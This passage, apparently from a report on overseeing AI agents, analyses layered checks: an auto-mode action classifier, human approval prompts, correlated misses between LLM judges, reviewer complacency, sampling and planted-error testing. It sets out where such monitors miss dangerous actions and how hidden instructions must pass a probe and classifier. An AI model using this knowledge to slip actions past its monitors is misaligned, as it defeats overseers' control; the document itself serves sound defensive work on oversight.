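The second stage can't reduce the misses, because it never reviews anything the first stage allowed. The 17% figure comes from about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

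Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones. On average, the first stage alone would block 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones. The two stages together would block 40 and miss 1.7, so adding the second stage would avoid about 810 false alarms but let through one more dangerous action.

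After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once. But auto mode also stops the agent and prompts the user after 20 blocks in a session. An agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

### A person and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands tested the other arrangement, in which either check can block a command. Anthropic published how many commands the classifier alone blocked (800) and how many the tester alone refused (6). The remaining cells can be calculated from the totals.

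| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, 110 of the 1,053 would get through. If their misses were independent, about 100 would (910 × 116 / 1,053), so the misses overlap more than expected. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. If every command were different, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments, but the article doesn't report how many were different.

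Adding the testers to the classifier cuts the misses only from 116 to 110, mainly because the testers' catch rate is just 13.6%. The overlap between their misses and the classifier's matters less. Even if the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116.

An approval prompt also justifies less of a person's time when a classifier has already screened the actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs £5,000, a prompt on its own is worth about 51 seconds of someone's attention. If the prompt catches only the six commands in 1,053 that the classifier allowed, it prevents about 3p of harm per action, enough to pay for two seconds of attention.

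These are calculations from published counts in which the testers and the classifier judged separately, and nobody tested the two working together. A person who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may check it less closely, or more closely because there are fewer prompts to review.

### Why two checks miss the same error

The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. The slices that prevent surgery on the wrong side of the body include rules for labelling scans and a second look at the marked site in the operating room, according to *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, reports that critics call the model simple and static. EBSCO's research guide reports that Reason himself later objected to investigators'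 focus on remote organisational causes, because the unsafe act sometimes matters most. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that two prominent critics got the model wrong, and Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, conclude that it is still relevant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for AI, with layers that are "independent and overlapping", though independence is the harder of the two to achieve.

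Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault defeats several layers. For example, the manager and a colleague may both read the agent's summary, which leaves out thirty complaints about late deliveries. Even if both read carefully, the second reader has no better chance than the first of noticing the omission. Similarly, if nobody has recorded that the supplier changed banks, the gate and the manager will both accept the old account number. Or someone may enter the spending limit in the purchasing policy as £25,000 instead of £2,500. An order for £21,000 then passes both the gate, which enforces the policy, and the bookkeeper, who looks up the limit in the same document.

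Let k be the share of errors that a common cause hides from every layer. If two layers miss the remaining errors independently, the combined miss rate is

k + (1 − k) × m₁ × m₂.

If two layers each miss 10% of errors (m₁ and m₂) and 2% of errors get past every layer for a shared reason (k), the pair misses about 3% of errors, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A third layer with the same miss rate reduces this to 2.1%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 2%. After the second layer, the money is better spent on finding the cause of the shared misses.

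Two checks can also fail together without sharing any document or data, because the same cases are hard for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later repetition used 48 programs from five coding agents and 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

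Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether several layers of checks on agents' actions catch more than one. He tested a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
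| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, n. Let P be the share of errors that all the layers miss and g the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Then

n = ln(P) / ln(g).

Two fully independent layers give n = 2. The rules and the model in the table give about 2.1, and the two models give about 1.3, so the second model adds roughly a third of a layer. Using a model from a different company did no better. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other four, n ranged from about 1.3 to 1.4.

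Mixing rules with a model is therefore probably better than using two models, but the evidence has limits. Yang reports no detectable link between the rules' misses and the models', but this doesn't show that there is none, and there were only seven joint misses. No attacker was trying to get past both. On a group of cloud-computing actions that the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 46 of 87, and a layer that misses half the errors can't help much even if it is independent. On another team's collection of risky code, all the layers missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped noticeably with the models'.

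Choosing checks by their individual scores can be misleading, as one of Yang's results shows. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a person as a miss. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed, because the models already caught those additional cases.

Models that judge text share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small models choose the better of two answers, each under two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.206. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information:

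n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models brought in more independent evidence, but the three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote (93.3%, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11), so extra judges must be accurate enough for their independence to help.

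*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Using a different kind of model doesn't always solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that the two kinds were wrong in the same places. Yang's rules may have done better because they don't interpret the text at all.

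### When people know that someone else is checking

Adding a second checker can make the first one less careful, because people sometimes put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team to be assessed, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the two partners found no more failures than one person did. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person.

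The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, while the others received images that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but omitted five defects in the last 80. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, and students working alone found 4.2.

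The two groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same amount of it, so a supervisor watching them would have seen no difference. The researchers suspect that the people working with the robot looked without taking in what they saw, much like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down numbers without noticing what they were.

The result is tentative. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value above the usual 0.05 threshold. The cause may also be something other than sharing. People search less well for things they rarely find, and the robot's partners had gone through 240 images without finding a single missed defect, while the others kept finding defects throughout.

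Even so, each pair found more defects than the robot or a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and its student partners found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 94, provided the students left its correct marks alone. Students working alone found about 80%. Reduced effort cancelled the benefit of a second checker in Cymek's experiment but removed only a small part of it here, because the robot missed so few defects.

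Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) covers 5,140 doses that observers watched nurses give at a children's hospital. Of these, 3,563 required a double check. Nurses almost always carried one out, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 3,296 cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), and each took an average of 6.4 minutes.

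When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). They may have paid more attention because they had a reason for doubt, or careful nurses may double-check more. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

### Keeping checks separate

Cymek's experiment suggests giving each checker feedback on their own catches and misses. For hospitals, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's check. This prevents a shared summary from causing both nurses to miss the same error. There is little evidence on how much this helps in practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, and only three reported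 whether and how they distinguished independent checks from those influenced by the first checker.

Software can keep its layers separate by withholding information. Anthropic doesn't pass the agent's explanations to the auto mode classifier, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly. A separate probe scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. A hidden instruction therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and produce an action that the classifier approves without seeing the instruction.

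The design is sensible, but the test results give little evidence of how much the layers add. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the layers to prevent.

A person adds most when she knows something the software doesn't. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without saying that it was allowed to overwrite the shared history. Only the user knows whether she meant to allow that. Asking her this in a prompt would add information the classifier lacks, whereas showing her the raw command mostly makes her repeat the classifier's work.

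Referring doubtful cases to a person also makes a layer look better than it is. One of Yang's models missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. If the person refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, about 8.7% of those actions would get past both the model and the person.

For the gloves, the manager could give her bookkeeper the supplier's web address and ask what 500 boxes would cost, without showing him the agent's report. If he answers £2,400 and the report lists £2,100, she knows to check the price again before the order goes out.

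## Which outputs should be checked, and how can one tell that checking works?

Suppose the clinic belongs to a group whose agent places 1,000 orders a month, and the manager has time to check 100 of them. She could choose 100 at random or the 100 that would do the most harm if wrong. If the agent rates its confidence in each order, she could instead choose the 100 with the lowest ratings.

| Which orders she checks | What she gains | What she is likely to miss |
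|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An estimate of the error rate | Any particular error, however serious |
| Highest stakes | Protection against the most expensive errors | Harmful errors in orders that look minor |
| Lowest confidence | More errors found per check, if the ratings mean something | Errors with a high confidence rating |

### What a clean sample proves

If the manager checks 100 random orders and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be well above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance that all 100 orders are correct is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, she can solve

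(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n after n checks without an error. Here, 100 such checks would give a limit of about 3%, which would still allow about 30 wrong orders a month. If she finds one error in the 100, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

The rule assumes that she notices every error in her sample. If she catches only 40% of them, a clean sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.4% (2.95% / 0.4). The limit also applies only to the system she sampled, so she has to check a new sample if the vendor replaces the model.

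*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the rule to work out how many clean checks someone needs before it makes sense to stop. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if nobody finds it. Checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error takes 100 hours to deal with instead of ten, the same formulas require about 3,600 clean drafts. Few organisations could check that many before the next model update, so sampling is a poor way to justify leaving high-stakes work unchecked.

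### Why the highest stakes need their own check

A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 orders has a 10% chance of including any particular one. If one order would send £21,000 to a fraudster, the manager will probably miss it, even though her sample gives a fair picture of the other 999. Checking 500 orders would still leave a 50% chance of missing it. She needs to pick out the orders that could cause such a loss and check all of them.

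She can sort orders by facts that the agent doesn't control, such as the amount, whether the payee is new, and whether the product is for patients with allergies. But an order's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do, since a £4 box of latex gloves could cause a severe reaction in an allergic patient. If she checks only large orders, she also won't learn the error rate among small ones.

### When stated confidence helps

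*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much confidence ratings can reduce the need for checking. The study tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work: extracting terms from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling accounts, classifying clients under regulations, summarising long filings, and comparing several filings. Each model did each task in three set-ups, with three repeats, producing 5,093 scored answers.

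Ahuja assumed that a reviewer inspects the least confident answers first and stops when no more than 1% of all answers are expected to still be wrong. He chose the stopping point using half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. Choosing it with knowledge of the errors in the test cases would have made the reviewer's job look easier than it is.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share a person must inspect | Error limit held on new cases |
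|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Confidence ratings therefore roughly halved the work, but too many errors got through in three of 20 cases. The self-checking set-up broke the error limit just once more than the set-up without self-checking, although Ahuja describes it as the only one that broke the limit. Self-checking also took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up.

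The 100% figure for the plain set-up exaggerates the difference because Ahuja assumes that a reviewer with no ratings to sort by must inspect everything. If 3.8% of a tool's answers are wrong, a perfect reviewer could bring the error rate down to 1% by checking a random 74% of the answers.

Confidence ratings can be useful only if wrong answers tend to get lower ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means the ratings separate the two perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. Ahuja required at least 0.70, but the average was 0.63 with ratings alone and 0.65 with self-checking. For summaries of real filings it was 0.52, so a reviewer who started with the lowest-rated statements would have done little better than one who chose at random.

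The manager can test this on her own agent by checking 100 orders with high ratings and 100 with low ones. If both groups contain about the same number of errors, she should ignore the ratings.

An overall accuracy score can hide a task that the system does very badly. One of Ahuja's models scored 0.927 across all six kinds of work but only 0.319 on reconciling accounts. The task was to check whether a closing balance matched the opening balance and a list of 15 to 24 transactions and, if not, to give the difference. The model did about as well as chance on the yes-or-no question and much worse on the amount. If the overall score counts every answer equally, reconciliation can't have made up more than about 11% of the answers, or the score would have been lower. A random sample of 100 answers would therefore contain at most about 11 of them on average, so it is better to sample each kind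 of task separately.

This was a small study by a single author, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones. Ahuja also found that one of his answer keys was wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers. The exact percentages may not carry over to other work, but the gap between 0.927 and 0.319 is too large for these problems to explain.

### Errors with no warning sign

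Sorting outputs by an AI system's confidence or flags can't find errors that the system can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, even assuming that AI found every error of the kinds it could detect. The number rose to 27 when people also reviewed some unflagged cases.

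People may be unable to correct doubtful answers even when the AI's low confidence correctly identifies them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a system referred to people the 122 items on which the AI was least confident, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 61% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they got the right answer only 29% of the time. The items were probably hard for people too, so the reviewer may need an outside source or a specialist rather than another look.

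The manager could use her 100 checks on 40 high-stakes orders, 30 low-confidence orders and 30 chosen at random from the rest. If the 30 random checks found no errors, the error rate among the remaining orders could still be as high as about 10%. After a year she would have 360 random checks, and if they were all clean and the system hadn't changed, that upper limit would fall to about 0.8%.

### Why people miss rare errors

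People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a search task modelled on jobs like looking for knives in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

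Later studies also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and about 40% when only 2% did, although the weapons were the same. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

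APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports the most extreme figures, which come from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The two groups contained different items, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The true effect is probably smaller than the average, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

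Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

Adding reviewers may not help, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss what they are looking for. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a majority vote tends to repeat mistakes that most students make.

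### Does the effect apply to AI output?

Little direct evidence shows that people checking AI-written text behave like people searching images. Naito argues that they do, and that each remaining error could therefore take more work to find as AI becomes more accurate. He also cites a theoretical analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. In the two experiments on approval prompts, people caught a larger share of unwanted actions when these were common, which fits this view, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

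Lijo tested a related idea on an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. When he told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he told it the true rate. This result from one model is weak evidence about how people would respond, but it is a reason not to tell an AI reviewer that the work is probably fine.

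Even if the effect is as strong for AI output, a more accurate system still leaves fewer undetected errors. At the 2005 miss rates, reviewers would miss 35 errors if 1,000 outputs contained 500, and three if they contained ten. But an organisation can't assume that the catch rate it measured on the less accurate system still holds for the more accurate one.

### Planting known errors

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use software that inserts an X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software then notifies the screener that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

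*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms.

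In a later experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. A reviewer who keeps finding planted price errors may therefore get better at spotting wrong prices but not at noticing a missing safety warning.

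These were simple letters, and real errors vary much more. Becker and colleagues report some evidence from actual airports: detection was better at airports that had adopted fake threats than at those that hadn't. But performance data from airport screening are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that some fake images look unrealistic, which could make them easier to spot than real threats.

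Planting errors can also increase false alarms. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 20% of the real images. They also labelled test images with known answers, and learned after each one whether they had been right. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

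Asking people for a probability worked better than asking for a yes or no. The researchers used the images with known answers to measure how much people's estimates were too low, then corrected the estimates for the real images. When nine people's answers were combined, the corrected estimates missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Combined yes-or-no answers missed about 28%.

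Feedback can weaken or strengthen the rarity effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Feedback on planted targets makes targets seem more common. It therefore seems better to tell reviewers about the planted errors they missed than to confirm each correct approval.

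### Measuring the catch rate

Even if planted errors don't make anyone more alert, they let the organisation estimate how many errors a checker catches, because it knows how many it planted. If the manager catches 40 of 50, her catch rate is about 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. If she also finds 12 real errors, there were probably about 15 (12 / 0.8), so she missed about three.

In two such tests, experts missed most of the errors planted in AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors.

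The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. A test without omissions would have overestimated how well the systems catch errors.

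The test should also include correct work. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends pairing each altered case with the correct original, to measure false alarms as well as errors caught. Whoever plants the errors also needs a list of them, to make sure none ends up in a real order.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two checkers can estimate how many errors they both missed without planting any. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of real errors that each finds, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

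N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the manager finds 20 errors in a batch of orders and her bookkeeper finds 15, 10 of which she also found. He therefore found half of the errors she found. If he also found half of all the errors, there are 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes that an error one checker finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the other. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands makes it possible to test this, because the true total was 1,053. The testers refused 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists:

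143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978.

The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the estimate of missed commands is much further off. The testers and the classifier together caught 943 commands, and the formula implies that both missed another 35, when the actual number was 110.

The estimate was too low because the two checkers found more of the same errors than chance would predict, as happens when some errors are easier for everyone to see. *Errors in visual search* suggests that this is more likely when some errors are hard to see. People missed clearly visible targets more or less at random, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly. The formula also misses errors that neither checker could ever find, such as Litvak's seven omissions.

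The estimate can also be too high if the manager mostly finds wrong prices and the bookkeeper mostly finds wrong quantities, because their lists will hardly overlap and the formula gives a higher number of hidden errors when there is less overlap. They can reduce this problem by estimating each kind of error separately. When both look for the same kind, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

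### Records that mislead

Organisations usually have other records of checking, but these can make poor checking look good. A high approval rate, like the 97% in Claude Code, doesn't show that anyone read the work. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described approving commands without examining them.

Review time is only a slightly better measure of whether checking works. Approving a 20-page report in ten seconds is a bad sign, but a long review may still miss errors. In the circuit board experiment, the group that missed more defects took about as long as the other group.

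Correction rates don't reliably show whether reviewers catch errors, although a reviewer who changes something has at least looked at it. In *EduPanel*, experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating. They often disagreed with a planted error without changing anything. If corrections fall, the AI system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

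Rechecking some of the approved work is more informative. If the bookkeeper rechecks 30 random orders that the manager approved, without seeing her notes, any error he finds is one she missed.

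## Which layer suits which task and risk?

A high catch rate doesn't help much if the check looks for the wrong kind of error. Four questions about a task narrow down which layer to use:

1. Can anyone undo the harm?
2. Can a competent person see the error in the result?
3. Does an independent record exist, meaning one that the AI system neither wrote nor can change?
4. How many items arrive per reviewer?

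Whether an action can be undone determines when to check it. If the glove supplier doesn't take returns, the clinic manager has to find any mistake before the order goes out, or an enforced limit has to block the order.

If reading or testing the result would reveal an error, inspection usually takes the least effort because the reviewer needs no other document. If it wouldn't but a record exists, she has to compare the result with the record. If neither helps, she has to fall back on weaker methods: repeating the work, delaying the action, or restricting what people do with the result.

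The fourth answer determines how much of this checking a person can do. In the table, "many" means more items than the reviewer has time to check carefully. M marks a choice that someone has measured on similar work, and R marks one based on reasoning.

| Can anyone undo the harm? | What reveals the error? | Few items per reviewer | Many items per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The result itself | Inspect every item, with tests chosen for the task (M) | Run automated tests on everything and inspect a random sample (R) |
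| Yes | A record | Check the claims that decide the choice (R) | Have software compare every claim, then open the sources for those it rejects (M) |
| Yes | Neither | Repeat the work independently (R) | Repeat a random sample (R) |
| No | The result itself | Inspect before release, and cap the possible loss (R) | Enforce a limit (M) |
| No | A record | Check the record before release (R) | Use a gate that looks up the record (M) |
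| No | Neither | Delay the action or leave the decision to a person (R) | Don't let the AI system act (R) |

Eight of the 12 cells rest on reasoning alone, and an M doesn't mean the layer works well. When Dissanayake and colleagues tested how people inspect code, participants fixed only 39% of the silent faults. The case for limiting frequent, irreversible actions is stronger, because a gate stopped every attack in the banking test, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

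Reviewers can easily answer the second question wrongly. Participants in the coding study were confident about most of the faults they left in place, so a reviewer's belief that she would notice an error is poor evidence that she would. Planting a few errors in the output and checking whether she finds them is a better test.

One task can also need more than one layer of checking. The manager can see a wrong quantity in the glove order but has to look up the price, and returning the gloves can't undo an allergic reaction.

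### Code, legal briefs and clinical summaries

Programmers can usually undo a bad code change by restoring the previous version. The typical error is code that passes the supplied tests but breaks a requirement nobody tested, like the billing program that ignored refunds. Running the code on an input chosen from the requirements can expose such an error. Someone who writes the tests without seeing the code is less likely to build the same misunderstanding into them.

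Testing won't find faults that appear only on inputs nobody tried, and restoring the old code won't bring back customer records that the new code deleted. An agent that changes live data therefore needs a limit as well, such as a rule that blocks deletions unless a recent backup exists.

In a legal brief, the typical error is a citation to a case that doesn't exist or doesn't support the argument. Source verification comes first because published judgments are an independent record, and lawyers have a professional duty to check them. The work is manageable, since the solicitor who relied on 45 citations could have checked them all in seven and a half hours at ten minutes each. Checking citations doesn't reveal a contrary judgment that the brief left out, so someone has to search for that separately, or the other side may find it first.

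A clinical summary can leave out an allergy or a recent change of dose. A doctor who reads only the summary can't see that anything is missing. Doctors missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, so reading a summary may not be enough.

The patient's notes are the record to check against, and where the doctor starts probably matters. If she looks up each statement in the summary, she may confirm them all and still not find the missing allergy. She will notice the gap if she instead lists the allergies, medicines and recent test results in the notes and looks for each in the summary. A prescribing system that blocks drugs on the patient's allergy list adds protection whatever the summary contains. None of these safeguards helps if nobody recorded the allergy.

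### Payments, data analyses and forecasts

Bank payments are numerous and hard to reverse, so a gate is the first layer to use. It can catch typical errors, such as a wrong payee or amount, by checking each payment against the account's records. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan suggests reserving human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty.

An agent can also follow every payment rule and still make a bad purchase. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could dispute the payment as unauthorised, because she had implicitly required a usable ticket.

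A minimum connection time would have blocked the booking, but only if someone had thought to set one. A rule that allows only refundable tickets is more useful because it covers mistakes that nobody foresaw. It also changes the answer to the first question, so a person can review the booking afterwards. It is too early to tell how common such purchases will be. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes adoption as still at an early stage.

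In a data analysis, an AI system can drop rows or compare the wrong groups and still produce a plausible number. The best check is for someone who hasn't seen the original code to recompute the main result from the raw data, which are the independent record. This takes much longer than reading the result, but even an experienced reader may be unable to tell from the result alone that 300 rows are missing.

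Developers of AI research systems often don't publish the material needed for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys what a reviewer could inspect for 24 systems, most of them for computational research. Of these, 83% released code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A seed is a starting number that fixes a program's random choices.) The paper also notes that agents that turn data into reports mostly grade their own work. The sample is small and covers research systems, so commercial tools for office data may differ.

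Selective reporting can survive even a perfect recomputation. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent comparisons on data with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Someone who recomputes only the comparison in the report will get the same misleading result. They need a log of all 20.

Forecasts are the hardest of the six cases to check. Their typical error is unjustified confidence, and no record can settle whether a forecast was right until the outcome is known. The manager can score past forecasts by checking whether about 70% of the events that a system rates as 70% likely happen. But in a sample of 20 such events, anywhere from 10 to 18 could easily happen even if the system meets this standard. The manager therefore needs a long record to judge how far to trust a system's forecasts, and even then the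 next one may be wrong.

### Work with no visible errors and no record

It is better to create a test where possible. Ding and colleagues describe how FunSearch, which writes programs to solve mathematical problems, keeps a program only if it passes an automatic evaluation. That contrasts with ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when it judged its own work.

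Tests of this kind are rare in fully automated research. Nine systems in the survey ran a closed loop, in which results from one round feed into the next. Seven only reran steps mechanically, and an eighth had a claim of validation but no outside check. The only one with external validation, CAMEO, dates from 2020 and doesn't use a language model. These counts are rough because the survey's raters agreed less about autonomy than about which files were public.

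When no test is available, someone can repeat the work independently and compare the answers. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two attempts are less likely to share errors. Suppose two people, or two AI systems, each answer the same 100 questions and get 20 wrong. If they never give the same wrong answer, every answer they agree on is right.

Suppose a shared misunderstanding gives two people the same wrong answer to ten of 100 questions. Each also gets ten of the other 90 wrong, independently and with different answers. They will both be right on about 71 questions (90 × 80/90 × 80/90) and agree on about 81 in total. About 12% of their shared answers will be wrong, compared with 20% of each person's answers. The second attempt is more useful if it starts from the original question and data, without the first attempt's notes.

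Delay helps if useful information will arrive in the meantime. Suppose the agent forecasts that the clinic will need 500 boxes over six months, and smaller orders cost £4.50 a box instead of £4.20. Buying 160 boxes first costs an extra £48, but the clinic can then check the forecast against two months of actual use. It also risks being left with at most 160 unwanted boxes instead of 500.

If a decision can't wait, the organisation can still restrict how people use the result. For example, a manager could consider an agent's forecast when placing an order, instead of letting it trigger the order automatically. This limits the forecast's influence only if she has her own reasons to disagree with it. If she always orders whatever the agent predicts, the effect is the same as automatic ordering.

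### One hour for 40 claims

The supplier report contains 40 claims. Checking them all at four minutes each would take 160 minutes, but the manager has an hour. If she checked 15 claims chosen at random, she would have a 62.5% chance of leaving out the latex claim and no time to inspect the report.

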